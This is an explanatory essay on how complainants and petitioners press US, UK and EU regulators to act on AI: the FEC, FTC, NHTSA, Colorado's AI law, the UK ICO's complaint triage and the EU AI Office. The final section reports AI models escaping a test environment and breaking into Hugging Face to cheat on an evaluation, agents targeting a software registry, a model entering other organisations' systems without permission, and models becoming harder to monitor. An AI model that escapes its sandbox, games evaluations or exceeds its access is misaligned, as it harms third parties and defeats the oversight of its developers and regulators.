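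One party can hold no more than three of the FEC's six seats, and the commission needs four votes to act. On 22 June 2023 the commissioners split three to three on whether even to ask for public comment. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's president, called this "a shocking failure even for a notoriously feckless agency", according to Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads* (2023). Opponents had objected that the petition left out a technical detail and that the FEC lacked the authority to do what the petition asked, according to Roll Call's *Group pushing FEC on deepfake ads submitting new petition* (2023).

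Public Citizen filed again on 13 July, and this time the commissioners voted unanimously to seek comment (Inside Political Law, *FEC Seeks Comment on AI Petition After Earlier Deadlock*, 2023). The commission received more than 2,000 comments.

On 19 September 2024, less than seven weeks before the presidential election, the FEC decided not to make a new rule and instead issued an "interpretive rule", a statement of how it reads the existing law. FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that the ban is "technology neutral", so it applies to AI just as it does to forged signatures or doctored photographs. The vote was five to one, according to AAPC's *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, which adds that the interpretive rule doesn't carry the force of law.

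Two FEC commissioners defended the interpretive rule in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*. They wrote that it provided "the sought-after clarity", but also called it "a small piece of the puzzle". Weissman had already criticised a draft in Public Citizen's *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, accusing the FEC of preparing to "punt" on a simple request.

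Public Citizen got the FEC to accept its main legal point, which is more than most petitioners in Walters's study got. But the ban covers only candidates and their agents who pose as an opponent, and anyone who poses as a candidate's representative to raise money. In March 2026 the Senate Republicans' campaign arm released an advertisement in which an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for a Texas Senate seat, narrates his own past posts. The advertisement carried a small watermark disclosing the use of AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico's words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026). Since the advertisement came from a party committee, the ban may not cover it, and a binding rule could not have changed who the statute covers. But a rule could have settled whether a small label stops an advertisement from being fraudulent.

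Congress could widen the ban itself. The AI Ads Act, a bill against fraudulent AI-made campaign material, would also write the FEC's bipartisan recommendations into law, according to *Sen. Schiff, Rep. Khanna Reintroduce Landmark Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026).

The FEC currently can't enforce its interpretation or make a new rule because it has had too few members since the spring of 2025. It is now down to two. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reports a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year limit for bringing a case. A Senate committee approved two nominees on 1 December 2026, and if the full Senate confirms them, the FEC will be able to act again.

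Campaign finance law has an unusual remedy for a regulator that can't or won't act. Anyone can file a complaint about a violation. If the FEC doesn't act on it within 120 days, the person who complained can ask a court to declare the inaction unlawful. If the court does so and the FEC doesn't comply within 30 days, that person can sue the alleged violator directly. The voters in *Akins* sued under the same provision after the FEC dismissed their complaint. Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic fundraising group, sued in February 2026 over a complaint it had filed the previous August (FEC, 2026). That dispute is about party spending, but a candidate whose opponent impersonated them with AI could use the same route.

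This arrangement seems better than a deadline alone, because a private suit can go ahead even when the commission can't hold a meeting and a court order to act would be of little use. The arrangement also leaves the FEC in charge as long as it does its job.

### A complaint about OpenAI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broad powers against unfair and deceptive business practices but no comparable duty to people who complain. Its rules let anyone request an investigation, but they don't make the requester a party to the case or set a deadline for a reply.

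On 30 March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about OpenAI and its GPT-4 model, then two weeks old. The group alleged that GPT-4 was biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety. It asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI, halt further commercial releases of GPT-4, require independent assessments of future models, set up a public system for reporting incidents, and start work on rules for generative AI.

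That July the Washington Post reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI. The agency had sent the company a 20-page demand for records, with questions about false statements ChatGPT made about real people and a bug that had exposed some users' data. It's hard to say whether the complaint had any influence. The timing fits and the subjects partly overlap, but the FTC generally keeps its investigations confidential and doesn't explain why it opens them.

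The FTC does not seem to have charged OpenAI, reached a settlement with it, or announced that the case is closed. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025 because newer models had replaced it. The FTC may have concluded that OpenAI did nothing illegal, dropped the case for other reasons, or left it open, and the people who complained have no right to find out which.

The group might have done better to file its request for rules separately, as a rulemaking petition. The FTC could still have refused, but it would have had to answer the group.

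The FTC's priorities have also changed. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of all FTC investigations begun under the previous administration, to make sure they didn't "unduly burden AI innovation". This would include the OpenAI investigation, if it was still open. In December 2025 the FTC cited the plan when it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews.

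### Presidential control of the commissions

Congress had designed the FTC to resist this kind of pressure. From 1914, the law allowed presidents to fire commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, President Trump fired commissioners Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya without alleging any of these. Slaughter was told that keeping her on would be "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

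She sued and won in a lower court, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the ruling that had upheld limits on firing FTC commissioners. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts held that the limits violate the Constitution. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the decision explicitly overrules *Humphrey's Executor*.

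Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the ruling lets the president remove at will the heads of many independent agencies besides the FTC. The Federal Reserve is an exception for now. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports that the Court ruled the same day that Trump could not fire a Fed governor.

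Commissioners still have fixed terms and must still follow the statutes, but one who wants to investigate a company the president favours now risks being fired for it. When the law lets an agency choose whether to act on a request about AI, the White House's view is likely to weigh heavily in the decision. The best argument for the ruling is that voters know whom to blame when an agency does nothing, which was difficult when the decision belonged to a group of officials they couldn't remove.

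For petitioners, the change makes these commissions more like EPA, whose head the president has always been able to fire at will. *Massachusetts v. EPA* and the chlorpyrifos rulings show that courts can still overrule such an agency when the statute limits its choices. But under *Heckler*, courts still generally can't review an agency's refusal to enforce, so a White House order to leave a company alone might never come before a judge.

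A president can weaken a commission by leaving seats empty as well as by firing members. Trump took about ten months to nominate anyone after the Federal Election Commission lost its quorum.

### Car-defect petitions

Car safety law gives petitioners a much firmer right to an answer than the FTC does. Anyone can petition the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate a suspected defect. The agency must grant or deny the petition within 120 days and publish its reasons for any denial.

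*Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988) shows the limits of this right. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had asked NHTSA to reopen an investigation into Ford cars whose automatic transmissions allegedly slipped from park into reverse. NHTSA refused, and the group sued. The D.C. Circuit first decided that it could review the refusal, then reheard the case and decided that it couldn't.

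The statute required NHTSA to answer petitions but didn't say when it had to grant them. The group pointed to NHTSA's regulations, which told officials to ask whether there was a "reasonable possibility" that an investigation would lead to an order against the manufacturer. But those regulations also let officials consider the agency's resources, priorities and chances of winning in court, which are judgements that *Heckler* left to agencies. A petitioner can therefore sue if NHTSA misses the 120-day limit, but probably can't get a court to review its reasons for refusing.

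NHTSA doesn't always meet its deadline for deciding petitions. In late 2019 an investor named Brian Sparks asked it to investigate reports that Tesla cars had accelerated when drivers didn't intend it. Tesla called the petition false and said it came from a short-seller, someone who profits when a company's share price falls. NHTSA examined crash data and denied the petition in January 2021, more than a year after receiving it. In a detailed published explanation, the agency said it had found no fault in the pedals, motor controls or brakes and concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

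This is roughly how an agency should treat a petitioner with a possible financial motive. The agency checked the claim against the evidence and published its findings, so others could check its reasoning even though a court probably wouldn't. It took about three times as long as the law allows, but a quick refusal without the data would have been less useful to Tesla's customers.

That petition was about sudden acceleration. NHTSA's largest case on driver-assistance software began without a defect petition. In August 2021 the agency opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to update the software. NHTSA had also begun requiring manufacturers to report crashes involving these systems. A body that collects its own reports depends less on outsiders to alert it to hazards,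 but it still has to decide whether to act on them.

Someone worried about driver-assistance software in general can instead petition NHTSA for a new safety standard. The same 120-day limit applies. A court could review a refusal under *Massachusetts v. EPA*, because the agency would be refusing to make a rule.

### How xAI challenged Colorado's AI law

Companies that want less regulation can petition too, but they often have a faster option. In May 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, a law against "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive AI law in the country. Among other things, it would have required employers that use such systems to run risk management programmes and assess the systems'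 impact. After delays, the law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

That April, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law. The company argued that the First Amendment protects its work on AI models because building one is an "expressive act". It also objected that it would have to alter its training data and system prompts to match Colorado's views on fairness and race. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* describes these claims.

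On 24 April, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit challenging the Colorado AI Act. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The department objected that the law would compel developers to discriminate on the basis of protected characteristics, and that it let them discriminate to promote diversity.

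Within three weeks of xAI's filing, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. The parties had asked for the pause together, according to HR Dive (2026). LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) refers to an injunction, which would wrongly suggest that xAI had persuaded a court to block the law. The judge's order gave xAI 28 days to renew its challenge once Colorado adopted either implementing rules or new legislation.

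Colorado's legislature then repealed the law before it took effect and replaced it with a weaker one, due to start on 1 January 2027. Rocky Mountain Voice described a draft that kept a duty to tell people when AI plays a part in an important decision about them, and to explain unfavourable decisions within 30 days. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's (EPIC's) *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* reports that the final version exempts many of the industries likely to use AI in such decisions. As under the original law, only the attorney general can enforce it, so people can't sue companies under it.

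xAI therefore saw the law it opposed disappear without a ruling on whether that law was constitutional. The lawsuit probably helped, but it's difficult to say how much. Legislators had already postponed the law and were working on amendments when the Justice Department stepped in, and the governor had publicly supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI rules.

EPIC notes that Colorado's attorney general must make rules before the new law takes effect. Because that duty is specific and has a deadline, a resident with standing would have a reasonable case if the attorney general missed it. But the lawsuit would seek rules under the weaker law, and couldn't restore the protections that the legislature removed.

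### Is it easier to challenge action than inaction?

The Colorado case suggests that it is. A company that a law regulates can usually show standing before the law takes effect, because it must either spend money to comply or risk a penalty. Someone who fears discrimination by an AI system often can't show an injury until it happens, and may not know about it even then.

A company that challenges a regulation can get a court to stop it from taking effect, and then carries on as before. A successful petitioner usually gets an order for the agency to answer, as in the chlorpyrifos case, and the agency may still refuse. Public Citizen received a refusal 14 months after its second petition, while xAI got a pause in under three weeks.

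That comparison exaggerates the difference, since Colorado agreed to the pause and xAI was challenging a statute rather than an agency's decision. Companies can't always get into court early either. In *FTC v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the company couldn't challenge the FTC's decision to start a case against it until the case was over. If the FTC had brought a case against OpenAI over GPT-4, OpenAI would probably have had to defend itself before the agency first.

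Companies' legal advantage over the people regulation protects is largest when an agency makes a general rule. Some of this advantage is justified, because a government that can impose penalties should have to defend its rules in court. But it lets a company challenge a rule as too strict before anyone has to comply, while the people the rule would protect may have to wait for an injury before they can challenge it as too weak.

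## Complaints to the UK data protection regulator

Unlike most people who ask a US agency to act on AI, people in the UK can insist on an investigation, at least on paper, if the problem involves their own personal data. The data protection regulator must investigate their complaint "to the extent appropriate" and tell them the outcome. It received almost 77,000 complaints in the year to March 2026, far more than it could examine closely, and it now records some without looking into them any further. A campaigner has threatened to sue over this.

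The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was the regulator until 30 September 2026. The Information Commission then took over with a new board and the same powers, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), a notice from DCMS, the government department responsible for the regulator. Most of the dispute took place under the ICO.

### Why a privacy regulator matters for AI

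Data protection law applies whenever an AI system uses information about an identifiable person, such as when a developer trains a model on people's posts, an employer lets software reject job applicants, or a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO)'s *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026) says the regulator has questioned developers of general-purpose AI models and is still discussing its remaining concerns with them. The ICO is also investigating Grok, xAI's chatbot. *The ICO at a turning point*, by Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues, explains that this investigation covers the model's safeguards against harmful outputs as well as its use of personal data. The ICO's *Temporary Acting Accounting Officer’s foreword* says a statutory code on developing and using AI is also due.

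Only people whose own data is at stake have the right to complain. A researcher who finds that a model can break into hospital networks could not use it unless the model had also misused the researcher's data. For those who can use it, the right is stronger than the one in the EU AI Act, which has no comparable requirement to answer complaints.

### What the regulator owes a complainant

The UK kept the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) after Brexit, with some changes, as the "UK GDPR". Three of its articles matter here:

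- Article 77 lets people complain if they think an organisation's use of their data breaks the law.
- Article 57 requires the regulator to handle each complaint, investigate it to the extent appropriate, and report the progress and outcome within a reasonable period.
- Article 78 gives people a remedy in court if the regulator doesn't handle the complaint, or doesn't tell them about its progress or outcome within three months.

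People enforce the three-month limit by applying to a tribunal under section 166 of the Data Protection Act 2018. The tribunal can order the regulator (the ICO) to respond, but it can't decide whether the response was right. In the Upper Tribunal case *Dr Michael Guy Smith v Information Commissioner* (2025), the ICO had overlooked one of Smith's emails. A tribunal could have ordered the ICO to answer it if he had asked for that. Instead, he had challenged the merits of the ICO's decision. That required judicial review, which is slower and can leave the loser paying the other side's costs.

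Complainants may not know that section 166 exists. In *John Evans v Information Commissioner* (2025), the ICO had told Evans by letter that he could take his own case to court or complain to an ombudsman, but had not mentioned section 166. This was poor treatment, because Article 77 requires the regulator to tell complainants about their remedy against it.

### Complaints and fines

Complaints roughly doubled to about 42,000 a year when the GDPR took effect in 2018. They were still at about that level in 2024/25, then rose by 81% the following year. The figures below come from the ICO's reports and from Bishop and colleagues' account of its last annual report. Years run from April to March.

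| | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints received | 42,315 | 76,743 |
| Answered within 90 days | 30% | 27.4% |
| Answered within six months | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Complaints open at the end of the year | 16,454 | 31,321 |
| Average age of an open complaint | 74 days | 124 days |
| Staff across the whole ICO (full-time equivalent) | 1,011 | 1,050 |

The ICO aims to answer 80% of complaints within 90 days and 90% within six months, and it missed both targets badly in 2025/26. A slow answer does not always break the law, because the ICO can meet the three-month limit by sending a progress report. The backlog was already growing before the surge. In a consultation paper, the ICO (2025) reported handling 35,901 complaints in 2024/25, about 6,400 fewer than it received. It also noted that people tired of waiting had begun to complain about the delay, which took staff away from the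 original complaints.

Campaigners focus on how rarely complaints lead to a penalty. Good Law Project's *We're challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026) reports nearly 40,000 complaints and two fines "last year", and more than 220,000 complaints over six years, with fewer than seven fines a year on average.

The one-year figures were out of date by the time the group published them in June 2026. According to Bishop and colleagues, the ICO issued eight fines under the UK GDPR in 2025/26, worth £32.4 million. Two of them, against Reddit and the outsourcing company Capita, made up nearly 90% of that amount. MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026) gives a total of £33.8 million, which matches Bishop and colleagues' figure after adding ten fines for nuisance calls, texts and similar marketing. More than half of the £33.8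 million was still under appeal.

So the ICO issued about one UK GDPR fine for every 9,600 complaints that year, rather than one for every 20,000. Neither ratio is a good measure of how it treats complaints, because some of the largest fines were for poor security, which the ICO often learns about when a company reports its own data breach.

Few complaints to the ICO seem to lead to formal action. Open Rights Group's *Reset the ICO* reports that only one of the 25,582 complaints it counted in 2024 did. That total is probably incomplete, because the ICO received far more complaints in each of the two financial years that overlap with 2024. The ICO issued no UK GDPR enforcement notices in 2024/25 (Erdos, 2025, *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25*). It issued two the next year.

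The ICO blames a shortage of resources. Civil Service World's *ICO warns of growing backlog and insufficient funds* (2026) reports that the ICO had not received what it needed to handle "unprecedented" demand. The table partly supports this, since staff numbers grew by only 4%. But the ICO also ended 2025/26 with a surplus of £5.5 million. Much of that was unbudgeted income, including an extra £2.6 million kept from fines, and the ICO may not have been able to use it to hire permanent staff. The shortage also partly reflects a choice about the regulator's role, since the ICO has argued that it wouldn't be "sustainable or responsible" for resources to grow as fast as complaints, according to Decision Marketing's *Complaints soar but ICO insists ‘we won’t react to noise’*.

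### How the ICO sorts complaints

The ICO introduced a new system of triage in February 2026. Under the ICO's *Data protection framework*, a complaint goes through these steps:

1. The ICO recommends that people complain to the organisation first. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, explains that since 19 June 2026 organisations have had to acknowledge such complaints within 30 days and respond without undue delay.
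2. If the person then complains to the ICO, staff check that the complaint is about personal data and that no other regulator should handle it.
3. Staff judge whether the harm is low, moderate or high.
4. They consider other factors, such as whether the problem affects many people or children, whether people had any choice about handing over their data, and whether the complaint fits the ICO's strategic priorities. They also ask whether the organisation has already fixed the problem.
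5. If the complaint seems to need more work, a case officer weighs the facts, asks for more information if necessary, and gives an outcome. Otherwise, the ICO may record it "for information purposes" without contacting the organisation.
6. A complainant who disagrees can ask for a review, and a reviewing officer replies within 30 days.

The ICO has published examples for its harm scale. Harm is low if an employer answers a request for someone's records two days late, leaves out a document, and then apologises and supplies it. It is moderate if an employer wrongly tells another employer that someone has a criminal conviction but corrects the mistake within a month. It is high if a school accidentally emails a child's medical details to every parent.

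Under the ICO's framework, a moderate harm that affects thousands of people could still get a full investigation, so Good Law Project overstates the framework when it says that the ICO shelves complaints about low or moderate harm. Even a high score doesn't guarantee a full investigation. In its consultation response, the ICO warned that when it is busy it may have to queue some high-harm cases or sort them again.

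The ICO also counts the complaints about each organisation. If it receives 12 in a month, it briefly reviews what it knows about that organisation, looking for patterns. It may then offer guidance, monitor the organisation, refer it for stronger action, or do nothing. It doesn't reopen closed complaints.

Some respondents to the consultation feared that organisations would keep their complaint numbers just under the threshold, or that groups would coordinate complaints to push an organisation over it. The ICO replied in *The proposed ‘threshold approach’* that reaching the threshold would never trigger action automatically. This removes most of the reward for flooding the regulator with complaints, just as a petition against a generic drug would be harmless if it couldn't delay the drug's approval.

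The threshold suits some AI problems better than others. If a popular chatbot falsely accuses real people of crimes, the ICO could easily receive 12 complaints about its developer in a month. But suppose 50 employers use the same faulty hiring software. Rejected applicants will mostly complain about the employer, because they may never learn who made the software. Each employer might attract one or two complaints, and the ICO would notice the pattern only if someone compared complaints across organisations.

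The ICO expected its response times to improve significantly after April 2026. They probably will, but recording a complaint counts as an outcome, so the figures could improve even if the ICO investigated less. The share of complaints that it records without further inquiry is therefore the more important figure, but according to the lawyers challenging the framework, the ICO's impact assessment didn't estimate it.

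### The threat to sue

Jim Killock runs the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and other digital rights. In a letter that became public in June 2026, his lawyers threatened the ICO with judicial review and asked it to withdraw or revise the framework. Mishcon de Reya's *Proposed claim for judicial review* sets out two grounds.

The first relies on a line of cases beginning with *Gillick* (1985). Under these cases, a policy is unlawful if one can see from the outset that it will lead officials to handle an identifiable set of cases unlawfully. Killock's lawyers say this set consists of the complaints that the ICO records without investigating. They accept that the ICO can choose how far to investigate, but say it cannot choose whether to investigate at all. In their view, triage only classifies a complaint, while investigating means assessing the facts to decide whether someone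 has complied with the law.

The second ground is that the framework frustrates the purpose of the UK GDPR. It comes from *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968). Dairy farmers in south-east England had complained about the prices the Milk Marketing Board paid them, and the minister refused to send their complaint to an investigating committee. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that he couldn't use his discretion to defeat the purpose of the statute that gave it to him. The minister then sent the complaint to the committee, which agreed with the farmers, but he declined to act on its findings.

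Killock's lawyers add that the harm test penalises people who complain early, before the harm can become lasting. They also expect companies to take the law less seriously if they know the ICO won't look into most minor breaches. Twelve of the 81 responses to the consultation raised a similar concern. The ICO rejected it, arguing that faster action on serious cases would give organisations more reason to comply. There isn't yet any data to settle this, but companies' lawyers have noticed the delays. Bishop and colleagues tell organisations that a slow regulator gives them more time to reconsider their compliance and fix problems.

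According to Good Law Project, which supports the challenge, the ICO's defence is that its initial sorting of a complaint counts as an investigation and that it has "exclusive discretion" over its resources. In Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints*, a spokesperson said complaints were at a record high and the ICO had to focus on those with the greatest risk of harm.

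Killock doesn't appear to have filed a claim. On 13 June Good Law Project said it would watch how the ICO handled complaints over the following months and sue if the regulator kept using the framework to ignore valid ones. Waiting may make legal sense. The usual three-month deadline for seeking judicial review of the framework's publication in February had passed by June, but someone whose complaint the ICO had only just recorded could probably bring a fresh case.

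The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, resigned in June 2026 during a workplace investigation. DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026) announces a wider review of the regulator's culture, accountability and governance, due to report in early 2027. The review isn't specifically about complaints from the public.

The government has shown no sign of siding with the campaigners. In *Information Commissioner's Office*, a written answer that month, Murray (2026), then a minister in the department responsible for the ICO, presented the framework as the regulator's way of addressing its backlog. According to the UK government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet*, the regulator has a new duty to publish a yearly report on its investigations, how long they took and which powers it used, which may help Parliament check whether the framework works.

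### What *Delo* allows

The leading UK case is *R (Delo) v Information Commissioner* (2023). Ben Delo had asked Wise, a payments company, for the data it held about him, and Wise withheld some of it. He complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which concluded that Wise had probably complied with the law and took no further action. Mondaq's *Clarifying complaints to the ICO* explains that Delo sought judicial review because the ICO had neither decided his complaint nor investigated it further.

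He lost in the Court of Appeal, which held that the ICO must receive and consider every complaint but has broad discretion over whether to investigate further. The ICO doesn't have to decide whether anyone broke the law. It was enough to "reach and express a view about the likelihood" of a breach. The court also noted that complaining to the ICO isn't meant to replace suing the company.

Both sides can use this ruling. The ICO relies on the broad discretion the ruling recognises. Killock's lawyers argue that the ICO must at least form a view about whether a breach is likely, which it can't do if it simply files the complaint away. In its response to the consultation, Open Rights Group (2025) pointed out that Delo had given the court no good reason to think that more investigation would change the result. The group reads the case as not allowing the ICO to close a complaint that comes with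 real evidence of a breach.

The lawyers' reading of *Delo* goes a little further than the judgment. The Court of Appeal said that a view about likelihood was sufficient, not that it was necessary. It also approved of the Upper Tribunal's ruling in a case Killock himself had brought, *James Killock and Michael Veale v The Information Commissioner* (2021), which accepted that the ICO could stop handling an individual complaint and use it in a wider investigation of an industry. The ICO could say that recording a complaint "for information purposes" is much the same, but the earlier case involved a wider investigation, whereas a complaint recorded now may never contribute to one.

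### What the EU court requires

Killock's lawyers also rely on two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union, both about the data protection authority in the German state of Hesse.

The first, usually called *SCHUFA* (2023), concerned people who had been released from their debts in insolvency proceedings. SCHUFA, a credit agency, kept this information after it was deleted from the public register, and the data protection authority rejected their complaints. The court held that an authority must handle complaints "with all due diligence", and that a complaint, unlike a petition, is a way of effectively protecting a person's rights. It also held that national courts must be able to review the authority's decision in full. The Advocate General, who advises the court, had written that authorities have some latitude in how they examine complaints but must handle them.

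In *Land Hessen* (2024), a savings bank employee had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined the employee, and the data protection authority decided not to take action against the bank, although the customer wanted it fined. The court held that an authority which finds a breach must act where action is appropriate, necessary and proportionate. It can decline to use its corrective powers, which include fines, only in exceptional cases, such as when the organisation has already put things right.

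*Land Hessen* applies once an authority has found a breach. Killock's lawyers argue that the ICO avoids reaching that point by never finding out whether there was a breach, which turns an exception into the general rule. This is a good argument about the purpose of the law, though the court did not say in its ruling how hard an authority must look for a breach.

EU court rulings from before 2021 generally still bind the UK's lower courts. Later rulings, including *SCHUFA* and *Land Hessen*, do not bind any UK court, but judges can take them into account. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), the Court of Appeal said a judge would need "sufficiently compelling legal reasons" to depart from the EU court's settled reading of the GDPR, because Parliament had kept the same wording. The Upper Tribunal suggested in *Smith* that *Land Hessen* might influence future High Court reviews of the ICO's decisions.

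A High Court judge would still have to follow *Delo* where it conflicts with the newer EU rulings. The EU rulings could therefore help Killock most on a point that *Delo* left open, such as whether the regulator must say how likely a breach is.

A challenge to the whole framework looks difficult. The framework lets staff investigate any complaint they think deserves it, and the ICO has promised to avoid blanket policies that exclude whole categories, so a court could easily decide that staff can apply it lawfully. The ICO would find it harder to defend a single case in which someone sent strong evidence of a breach and got back a letter saying only that it had recorded the complaint.

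The regulator could avoid much of this risk by adding a sentence to those letters saying whether, on the evidence so far, the organisation probably broke the law. The complainant could then show the letter to the organisation. But the regulator would often be judging an organisation after hearing from only one side.

### Frequent complainants and slow cases in the EU

A regulator with too many complaints might also want to turn away the people who complain most. The GDPR lets authorities charge a fee for "excessive" requests or refuse to act on them. In C-416/23, the Austrian authority had used this rule against a man who sent it 77 similar complaints in about 20 months, each about a different organisation's failure to respect his rights.

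The EU court ruled in January 2025 that a person's complaints aren't excessive just because there are many of them. The data protection authority must show that the person is abusing the right to complain, for instance by filing complaints that aren't needed to protect their rights. If an authority can't cope with the volume of legitimate complaints, the member state is responsible for giving it more resources. The UK GDPR kept the rule on excessive requests, so a UK court would probably pay attention to this ruling. The ruling may soon matter more, since Baker McKenzie tells companies to prepare for more complaints written with AI.

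The EU has also tried to deal with delay. Complaints about large technology companies often involve people in several countries. One national authority, usually the one in the country where the company has its European headquarters, leads the case while the others wait. In November 2025, the EU adopted a regulation that generally gives the lead authority 15 months to propose a decision, with up to 12 more if the case is complex. Simpler cases have a limit of 12 months. The rules apply from April 2027.

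The fifteen-month deadline is long given how quickly AI changes, and it covers only a proposed decision, but it will give complainants a date to point to if they go to court over delay. UK complainants will have no such date, because after the three-month progress report, UK law requires only that the regulator give them an outcome within a "reasonable period".

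## Complaints to the European Union's AI Office

In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and that they did it to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. At the time, the EU AI Office was days away from gaining the power to punish developers of general-purpose AI models.

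Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the EU AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI did notify the Office of the incident, but it's unclear whether the notice arrived before or after the blog post, so Benifei may still have been right about the order.

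His complaint fits a second incident better. On 11 September, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the Office knew about the incident but that OpenAI had not filed a formal report. The company also hadn't reported a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised chat forum. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it isn't very clear how serious an incident must be.

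It's also disputed whether the Act covers the Hugging Face incident. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI was running an internal test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the rules cover models that escape from testing. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI did have to report this incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

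Whether the exemption applies probably depends in part on which model a company is testing. Stan describes one of the two models as OpenAI's flagship, and if it was already on sale, the exemption is hard to apply. A company that tests only unreleased models has a better claim to the exemption, even though an escape would be just as dangerous to outsiders. Where the exemption applies, a better complaint system wouldn't help, because there would be no infringement to complain about.

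### The AI Office's first steps

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Office couldn't enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to fix a problem or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The AI Office has few staff for this work. Stan counts 36 in the unit that evaluates models. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), a Commission official says the AI safety team has 38 of the Office's 145 staff. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

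The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. This is consistent with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. News reports in mid-October could give the impression that the Office had only just sent the requests.

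Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Office had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

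Virkkunen didn't name the companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Euronews reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Anthropic was involved because one of its models had got into the systems of three other organisations without permission. Both companies had already volunteered some documents, but the Office decided these weren't enough.

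In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By 6 December it was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

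This is quick compared with the chlorpyrifos case. The Office sent questions 22 days after it got the power to insist on answers. But nearly five months after the break-in, it hadn't formally accused anyone of breaking the law. It also seems to have acted on news reports and the companies' own notices, so the episode shows little about how the Office responds when a member of the public reports a hazard.

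### Who may report what

There are four formal routes to the Office, and they differ in who can use them:

| Route | Who may use it | What it covers | Can the sender stay anonymous? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint tool (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the Office alone supervises | No |
| Downstream channel (Article 89(2)) | Companies that build AI systems on another firm's general-purpose model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by that firm | No |
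| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a developer | Violations involving general-purpose models or systems the Office supervises | Yes |
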